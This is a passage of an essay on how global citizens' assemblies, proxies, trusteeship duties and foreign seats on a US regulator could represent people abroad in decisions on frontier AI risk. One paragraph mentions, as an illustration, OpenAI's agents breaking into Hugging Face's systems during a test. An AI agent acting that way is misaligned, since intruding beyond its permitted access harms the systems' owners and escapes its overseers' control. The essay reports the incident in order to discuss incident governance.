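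The power to choose the question would matter more in an assembly on AI. Asking how the world should share the benefits of superintelligence assumes that somebody will build it, while asking how to prevent extinction assumes a danger that some experts deny. Almost anyone who could afford to fund such an assembly has an interest in its conclusions, including AI developers, foundations that campaign for a ban, and governments competing to develop AI.

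Several precautions would reduce the organisers' control. People who disagree about the risk could form a board that approves the briefing papers. Deliberative polls already use boards like this, and a company would find it difficult to discredit a briefing that its own representative had approved. Assembly members could call their own witnesses and add questions. Several funders could share the cost, with none able to withdraw money after an unwelcome interim result. The organisers would still have some control, because somebody has to appoint the board.

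Consensus can also hide disagreement. The food assembly's members discussed their differences until they agreed on 22 calls, though the organisers say they do not force agreement. That may be useful for farming policy, because governments want proposals with wide support. But if an assembly had to decide how much AI risk is acceptable, members who firmly reject any gamble with human survival might go along with a vague sentence about caution, and outsiders would not know even if those members made up a third of the assembly. An assembly on AI should therefore publish anonymous individual votes taken before and after discussion, as a deliberative poll does.

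### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

None of the global exercises produced binding decisions. National assemblies have had more success when a government promised in advance what it would do with the result. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament put the question to a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in 2018. The referendum let the voters who would live under the new law accept or reject it, which met the objection that a small group had decided for the rest.

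President Macron made a looser promise to the 150 members of France's climate convention. He said he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. The members later rated the government's treatment of their work at about three out of ten. Landemore and Wilson still credit the convention with influencing the most ambitious climate bill in French history, though a bill can go further than earlier ones and still fall well short of what the members asked for.

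Ireland's parliament and referendums could turn its assemblies' recommendations into law, but a global assembly has no world equivalent of either. Landemore compares a global text on AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She adds that states which refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and shared supplies of chips. That threat is weak against the United States, because other countries depend on it for both. The comparison with the Declaration also fits poorly with her sense of urgency, because the Declaration took decades to gain influence and she thinks there may be only months to act.

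A deeper objection is that assemblies leave out the organisations through which people usually get power. Unlike a global assembly, whose members go home after eight weeks, parties, unions and churches last for years. They can bargain, remember who broke a promise, and punish a government at the next election. When Americans argued over a new formula for allocating donated kidneys, doctors, patients and donors' families reached a compromise that most could accept. This took about ten years, and they managed it partly because they had to keep dealing with one another.

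That is a good reason not to rely on assemblies alone. But the lasting organisations are national, and most have no members abroad, so they cannot speak for people in other countries. An assembly could produce a demand that unions and campaigners in many countries take up and keep pressing after the assembly ends.

### Language and AI summaries

Translation takes up much of a global assembly's time. If interpreting takes half of a 42-hour programme, 21 hours remain for discussion, or about two hours of speaking time per person in a group of ten. Members who rely on a local host to understand the experts also depend on how well the host understands them. Many AI safety terms, such as "alignment", have no settled equivalent in most languages, so the interpreter may decide what members hear.

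AI translation could save much of that time, and AI systems could also summarise what thousands of groups say. Landemore accepts that these summaries are risky because current models tend to reflect a narrower range of moral views than people hold. If 70 per cent of people in one region want to stop frontier training and 70 per cent in an equally large region want to speed it up, the average is an even split. A model that reported this as general support for a balanced approach would describe neither region. Landemore would report results by region and have several models argue with one another, leaving a record of their disagreements that people could check. She concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

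Summarising may also be part of an assembly's purpose. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that assemblies build the capacities people need to do democratic work together, and that people lose these capacities without practice. If so, members should use AI for translation but work out compromises themselves.

### Which questions to give an assembly

The climate assemblies had months to work on broad questions. The most suitable question about frontier AI is similarly broad and cannot be answered by expertise alone: how much risk is acceptable, and for what benefits?

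Members need not settle the disputed estimates first. Organisers could ask what they would accept if the chance of extinction were one in 100, one in 10,000 or one in a million, and how their answers would change if a training run was likely to bring a cure for a common cancer five years sooner. Inspectors could then compare their own estimate with the members' limits. A company would still gain by lowering its estimate, but it would have to persuade the inspectors, and the members' limit would stay the same.

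Officials and engineers, not a citizens' assembly, have to make the decisions during an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, somebody had to find out quickly what the agents had done and stop them. Assembly members who meet online for three hours at a time could not have helped, and sharing the technical details with them might have shown other attackers how to repeat the break-in.

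Members could nevertheless decide in advance what officials and companies must do in an emergency. They might say which events require a developer to shut a model down, how soon it must warn other countries, and when emergency powers expire. After an incident, a new group could take its time examining whether the company and the officials had followed those rules. But it would need to see internal records and question the people responsible, and only a government with authority over the company could compel this cooperation.

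## Could national institutions represent people abroad?

A national regulator could make an AI developer hand over its test results, which no global assembly can do. The bills before Congress would create such a regulator, but it would answer only to Americans. Political theorists have proposed three ways a national institution could represent outsiders. Someone within the country could speak for them, officials could have a duty to weigh their interests, or outsiders could choose some of its members.

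### Someone to speak for outsiders

In 1996 the British political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. As Ekeli (2016) explains in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, only environmentalists could stand or vote in elections for these seats, because Dobson assumed that they cared about posterity and understood the environment. Their representatives could propose bills and vote like other members, and the environmentalists could remove any who neglected future people. Theorists call this proxy representation, because one group votes or speaks on behalf of another that cannot.

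Robyn Eckersley, another environmental theorist, would extend representation to everyone a decision puts at risk, whatever their nationality, generation or species. In a 2000 essay, which Saward (2006) discusses in *Representation*, she described two obstacles. Representatives may not know absent people's interests, and they may not want to act on them. She suggested compulsory reports on the state of the environment to help with the first.

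Dobson's scheme uses proxies to represent people who do not yet exist. A nurse in Nairobi can speak for herself, so a proxy is a poor substitute for asking her. But a proxy could act within days of a dangerous test result and could see secret evidence. A proxy may also be the best spokesman available to people whose own governments silence them.

It is hard to say who should choose this proxy. Development charities might want poor countries to get new medicines sooner, while campaigners against extinction risk might want a ban. Ekeli objects that Dobson gives one lobby a privileged position on questions about which reasonable people disagree. Choosing either group here would do the same. Saward adds that representatives partly create the interests they claim to represent. An advocate who announced that Africans wanted a pause would be giving one account of African opinion, which Africans,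 unlike future generations, could dispute. She should therefore have to publish her positions and invite people abroad to challenge them.

Dobson's environmentalists would also have two votes each, one for ordinary members and one for the reserved seats. He suggested that they could give up the ordinary vote, but American voters would probably still resent a special electorate. Voters might accept a proxy appointed by Congress, because nobody would gain an extra vote, but the proxy would owe her job to people she might need to criticise.

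Under Ekeli's own proposal, which needs no special representatives, one-third of the legislators could delay a bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it, if they made a plausible case that it would seriously harm posterity. Their opponents could then try to rebut the case in court. Congress could adopt a similar rule for laws that endanger people abroad, and American voters would still choose every legislator. But a member from Ohio who used the rule for the nurse's benefit would soon have to face voters there, who might object.

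A national institution could also change its decision rule instead of the people applying it. Utrecht University's *Environmental movements don't resonate with the problems of ordinary citizens* describes the precautionary principle as a form of proxy representation. In its usual form, the principle is that officials should act against a serious danger without waiting for full proof. If a developer had to show that a model was safe before training it, the nurse would be better protected even if nobody at the regulator considered people in Kenya.

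### The state as a trustee

Under trusteeship, officials themselves have a duty to consider outsiders. Benvenisti (2013) argues in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* that governments hold power on behalf of all humanity as well as their own people. He gives three reasons. First, one nation's self-government can undermine other peoples' control over their lives. Second, foreigners and citizens have equal moral worth, so governments must justify treating them differently. Third, each state occupies part of an earth that belongs to everybody.

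Benvenisti deliberately keeps the resulting duties small. A state may put its own citizens first, but it must consider foreigners' interests and give those it affects a voice in its decisions. It must accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so, and in a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. These duties apply whether or not other states do the same.

A regulator could meet the no-cost duty easily, for example by telling Kenya's health ministry about a dangerous result as soon as it told the American one. The duty to weigh foreign interests would have much larger effects. In the earlier example of a licensed training run with a one per cent risk of extinction, American residents gained 34 million life-years in total and people elsewhere lost about 3.1 billion. The regulator would have to refuse the run unless it valued a resident's life-year at more than about 90 times a foreigner's.

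But if the regulator put the risk at 0.1 per cent, the threshold would rise to about half. A regulator that gave foreigners a tenth of the weight of residents would refuse the run on the first estimate and approve it on the second. The nurse therefore needs someone who can check the estimate at least as much as she needs the duty.

The two best-known accounts of trusteeship disagree about whether the nurse is owed anything. According to William & Mary Law School's summary, *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, by the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, argues that states hold sovereignty as trustees for their own nationals and for foreign nationals subject to their jurisdiction. That covers a Kenyan student in California but probably not the nurse, for the same reason that the all-subjected principle leaves her out. In a later reply to critics, Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018) combine trusteeship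 with a ban on unilateralism, which in their theory stops one party from dictating terms to another. A state that decides alone how much danger the whole world will bear comes close to breaking that ban.

Nobody chooses a state to be their trustee, and outsiders cannot dismiss it. Colonial powers also claimed to rule for the good of their subjects. Benvenisti replies that his version of trusteeship limits powerful states and gives them no licence to intervene abroad. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he insists that outsiders must have an effective voice and that states must be really accountable to them, because policies that merely benefit people treat them "as objects rather than as agents". He looks to national and international courts to review what states do.

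International law gives some support to the idea that national institutions could represent people abroad. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on Benvenisti's research project concludes that the law already imposes some duties towards outsiders. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, reads this as rejecting purely domestic ideas of a state's responsibility. But the court was discussing fairness between generations, and its advisory opinions do not bind states.

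American climate policy shows how fragile a duty like this can be. To decide whether a rule is worth its cost, federal agencies have used an estimate of the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide and estimated about $50. The first Trump administration counted mainly damage inside the United States and used a figure between $1 and $7. President Biden went back to the global figure, and Trump abandoned it again in 2025. Each change of president altered how much harm to foreigners counted, without any change to their formal representation.

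Home voters may still find trusteeship the easiest model to accept, because they keep their votes and their priority. They would also like Chinese officials to follow it.

### Seats that outsiders fill

The American political scientist Philippe Schmitter suggested in 1997 that neighbouring states should give each other two or three seats in their parliaments. Niesen reports in *Re-Inventing the Wheel?* that these members could speak and obtain documents but not vote. They would warn the public when a proposed law was likely to hurt people across the border.

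Niesen traces the idea back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In 1789 Bentham proposed that the French and English legislatures exchange a few members to reduce national hatreds. In 1822 he dropped the exchange and advised any elected legislature to admit a few foreigners for its own benefit. These foreigners could speak and propose motions but not vote, since a person can supply useful information without having a right to decide. Proposing motions matters because it can force a parliament to discuss something it would prefer to ignore.

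Blatter goes further in *Let me vote in your country* and proposes giving outsiders a vote. Citizens of participating states could register as "consociated citizens" of another state and elect a few members of its parliament. To vote on a bill, these members would have to show how it affected the people who elected them. The national members could reject their claim, but would have to give reasons. Partner states would reserve the same share of seats for each other, such as five of 500 in one and three of 300 in the other. Home voters would therefore gain equal representation abroad, whereas earlier campaigners for the votes of workers and women could not promise existing voters an equal return.

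Critics disagree about whether Blatter's proposal is too weak or too strong. Koenig-Archibugi, in *Europeanising parliaments or parliamentarising Europe?*, points out that national members would still control the agenda, including whether to admit the outsiders at all. Bauböck, in *In Defence of Adhocery*, thinks that letting outsiders elect a country's government would allow them to dominate its citizens. He prefers separate arrangements for each problem as it arises, such as a joint meeting of two parliaments. He allows that outsiders may be owed a veto over decisions that would hurt them very badly.

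Koenig-Archibugi's idea of "fuzzy citizenship" addresses how much voting power outsiders should have. In fuzzy set theory, a person can belong to a group to a degree between 0 and 1, instead of only being in or out. Blatter combines this with a proportional idea of equality to defend giving outsiders a smaller share of power than citizens.

People abroad would have to count for very little if Americans are to keep control. Suppose every resident of the United States counts as 1 and seats in Congress follow the totals. If each of the 7.86 billion people elsewhere counted as 0.01, they would hold about 19 per cent of the seats. Above about 0.043, they would have a majority. On an issue that threatens everyone's life equally, each would count as close to 1, leaving Americans with 4 per cent of the seats. That share is tolerable in a body that deals only with extinction risk, but not in one that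 also sets American taxes.

Reciprocity is also a weaker incentive for AI than for the euro, Blatter's main example. Kenya has no frontier developers, so an American seat in Kenya's parliament would not make Americans safer. A seat beside China's AI officials would be worth much more to them, but China would want one in return. Koenig-Archibugi cites the political theorist Jon Elster's finding that historical schemes in which groups voted for each other's representatives rarely reduced conflict between them. Koenig-Archibugi is more hopeful about Europe, where Lucy Kinski found that national legislators already often claim to speak for citizens of other EU countries.

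### Offices and seats that already exist

No state has built any of these models in full, but several institutions contain part of the design.

| Institution | Who chooses | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales, since 2016 | Welsh ministers | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations, to which they must publish a reply |
| Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, Hungary, 2008–2011 | Parliament, by a two-thirds majority | Investigated complaints, obtained documents and called on polluters to stop |
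| Tribal representatives in Maine's House of Representatives | Members of each tribe | Speak, sit on committees and introduce bills, but have no vote on the floor |
| Seats for citizens abroad, France and Italy | Citizens living in other countries | The same as other members |
| Votes for permanent residents, New Zealand, since 1975 | Resident non-citizens, voting with everyone else | An ordinary vote in national elections |
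| Comments on proposed US federal rules | Anyone may write, from any country | Agencies must respond to significant comments |

The Welsh commissioner's best-known campaign was against a motorway south of Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, who then held the office, argued that it would fail future generations. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019 although a planning inspector had supported it. But Drakeford said he would have refused the road on cost alone. Howe helped shape the public argument, but nobody can show that she changed the decision.

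Hungary's commissioner had stronger powers, but the post did not last as long. Less than four years after the first commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, took office, a new constitution abolished the independent post and replaced it with a deputy to the general ombudsman. Israel had a similar commissioner from 2001, who could delay a bill by asking parliament for time to prepare an opinion on it. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Tremmel (2021), in *Four Branches Model of Government*, argues that such offices should be able to propose laws instead of delaying or preventing them, so that they remain democratically legitimate. That might also give parliaments less reason to abolish them. Future people had no votes to defend either office, and people abroad would have none to defend an office that represented them.

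Maine's tribes have sent non-voting representatives to the state legislature since the nineteenth century. One of them, Donna Loring of the Penobscot Nation, sponsored the 2001 law requiring schools to teach Native American history. The tribes have had much less success in changing how power is distributed. In 2015 the Penobscot and Passamaquoddy withdrew their representatives in a dispute over sovereignty and fishing rights. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill to extend the benefits of more federal laws to the tribes, but the governor vetoed it. Members of the tribes can also vote in ordinary state elections, which the nurse cannot, so a non-voting seat would probably achieve less for her than it has for them.

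Some states reserve seats for citizens abroad, which shows that a state can run an election all over the world. French citizens abroad elect 11 of the 577 members of the National Assembly, and Italians abroad elect 8 of 400 deputies. Italy has about six million registered citizens abroad, so each of those deputies represents about 750,000 people, five times as many as a deputy at home. Still, a few seats can be decisive, as in 2006, when the overseas senators gave Romano Prodi's coalition its narrow majority in Italy's Senate. These voters are citizens, though, and most Italians see them as part of the nation.

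New Zealand has let foreign residents vote for half a century without losing control of its affairs, though these voters live under the laws they help to make. Their influence is hard to isolate. Sweden, which gave non-citizens the vote in local elections in 1976, provides better evidence. The political scientist Kåre Vernby found that spending on education and on social and family services then rose substantially in towns where non-citizens formed a sizeable part of the electorate. Their votes seem to have increased spending, which advice from a commissioner has not clearly done.

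Commenting on US rules is the one channel already open to the nurse. An agency that ignores a serious objection, even one from abroad, risks having a court strike down its rule. The effect of foreign comments is difficult to measure, as the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 shows. The Commerce Department invited comments on the rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips, and governments it had placed in a less favoured group protested. In May the department announced that it would rescind the rule, partly because of the damage to relations with dozens of countries. But Nvidia had also campaigned hard against the rule, and a new president had taken office. Agencies may also skip the comment process for rules that involve foreign affairs or the military, and a government could easily put frontier AI in that category.

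### A regulator with room for outsiders

Suppose Congress creates a five-member board that can block a frontier model, and a developer asks it to approve a training run. Congress could add four provisions for people abroad, listed here in increasing order of power.

The simplest option is a duty to publish the risks to people abroad. Before deciding, the board would release its estimate of the danger, the range of expert disagreement, the likely effects outside the United States and what its testers could not check. It would leave out anything that could help someone build a weapon, translate the rest, and allow perhaps 60 days for comments. European states already do something similar for industrial projects. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government planning a project that could cause serious harm across a border must notify its neighbours and let their people comment. The United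 States signed the convention but never ratified it. This duty would give the nurse something to object to, and would let scientists in Kenya or at the UN test the board's reasoning.

Unlike readers of a summary, an advocate for foreign publics could see the full evaluations, question the developer and file objections that the board would have to answer in writing. If the board failed to answer, she could take it to court. American law has close precedents. Many states employ a lawyer to argue for household customers when a utility company wants to raise its prices. Since 2015, the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance has been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearances, who can argue for privacy against the government.

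If the developer put the risk at 0.1 per cent and the advocate could show that its tests supported only a figure of "below one per cent", she might turn an approval into a refusal. But if everyone agreed on the estimate and the board cared less about foreigners, she could only make it say so in public.

The advocate would also need instructions, since without them she would be an American guessing what people abroad wanted. A global citizens' assembly could provide them by setting the level of risk it would accept. She would argue for that limit before the board and report back to the assembly each year. The US president could appoint her from a list drawn up by foreign scientific academies, which would give outsiders some part in the choice.

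A foreign delegate with a non-voting seat would bring direct knowledge of conditions abroad. On Bentham's model, the delegate could also put items on the agenda, for example by making the board discuss whether a developer had warned other countries about an accident. But one seat cannot represent 7.86 billion people very well. If five regions took turns for two years each, Africa would have a delegate for two years in every ten, and the most dangerous decisions might come in the other eight. Five delegates who could speak but not vote would be better, and Americans would give up no more control than with one.

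Replacing one of the five American members with a voting member chosen by outsiders would give outsiders real but limited power. The new member's vote would decide the outcome only when the other four split evenly. If each of those four independently had an 80 per cent chance of approving a run, this would happen about 15 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent chance each, it would happen about 38 per cent of the time. Requiring four of the five votes for approval would increase the foreign member's influence without adding another seat, since that member and any one colleague could stop a run.

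### What American law allows

The most important American case on foreign participation is *Bluman v. FEC* (2011). Two foreigners living temporarily in New York, a Canadian lawyer and a doctor with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to give money to American candidates. A federal court upheld the law that forbids this. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote for the court that the country has a compelling interest in limiting foreigners' participation in "activities of American democratic self-government". The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without writing an opinion.

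The judgment concerned spending on elections, and it left foreigners free to argue about political issues. A duty to publish, a comment period and an American advocate all seem compatible with it. But its reasoning covers governing as well as voting, so opponents of a foreign voting member would cite it.

Seats in Congress face a firmer barrier. The Constitution requires members of the House to have been citizens for seven years and senators for nine, and has the people of the states elect them. Blatter's scheme would therefore need a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both chambers and 38 of the 50 states. Non-voting seats would be easier to create. The House already has six non-voting members, for Washington, DC, Puerto Rico and four other territories, and Congress created all six seats by ordinary law. But their constituents live on US territory, and no delegate has ever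 represented a foreign population.

The Constitution lets only the president, the head of a department or a court appoint officers of the United States, meaning people who exercise significant federal authority. Foreigners could therefore suggest names for a voting seat on a regulator but could not elect its holder. The president might also be able to dismiss that person. In 2025 Trump removed members of several independent commissions, and an advocate who embarrassed the White House might be removed too.

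People abroad would also have trouble enforcing any of these arrangements themselves. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Congress would have to give people abroad, or an advocate acting for them, a statutory right to sue a board that broke its duties.

### Spies, captured delegates and angry voters

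The test results of a frontier model can show how to misuse it, so a foreign delegate with full access would be a target for intelligence services. The US normally grants security clearances only to its citizens. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US can count as exporting it to their home country.

Bentham met the same objection when he proposed that countries at war should accept each other's residents to look after prisoners. He answered that a known enemy could hardly be a spy, since the host could watch him and read his letters, and that a government wanting a spy could hire a local. This is only partly convincing for AI, because a resident counting prisoners would learn little that could hurt his hosts, whereas a few pages on how a model designs a virus could be very dangerous. It would be safer to let the American advocate see everything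 and to give foreign delegates the test results but not the methods.

Capture is harder to prevent. If governments choose the delegates, China's delegates would speak for the Chinese government, and delegates from poorer countries might vote the way their country's largest lender wanted. Choosing delegates by lot from people with relevant knowledge would make them harder to control in advance, though a government could still threaten their families. An American advocate would avoid that danger, but the industry might capture her instead, particularly if she hoped to work for a developer later.

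Domestic voters may be the greatest obstacle. Goodin, who favours letting outsiders vote, observes in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* that people who already have the vote usually resist sharing it. Middle-class Britons, for example, soon lost interest in extending the vote to workers after gaining it themselves in 1832. Bauböck suspects that seating a few German delegates in the Greek parliament during the euro crisis, and a few Greeks in the German one, might only have fuelled populist anger. An American politician could win votes by promising to expel the foreigners from the AI board, and the current US administration has already rejected much weaker forms of global governance.

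Bentham's appeal to self-interest might work better on such voters than an appeal to fairness. Foreign delegates may notice dangers that Americans have missed, and allies are more likely to trust an American approval if they have seen how the board reached it. The United States could also offer access only to countries that admit an American delegate to their regulators. This exchange falls short of Benvenisti's standard because Kenya would have little to offer, so the duty to publish should still apply to everyone. But the exchange would give Americans a reason to keep the arrangement, because if a later Congress abolished the foreign seats, as Hungary abolished its commissioner, the United States would lose its seats abroad.
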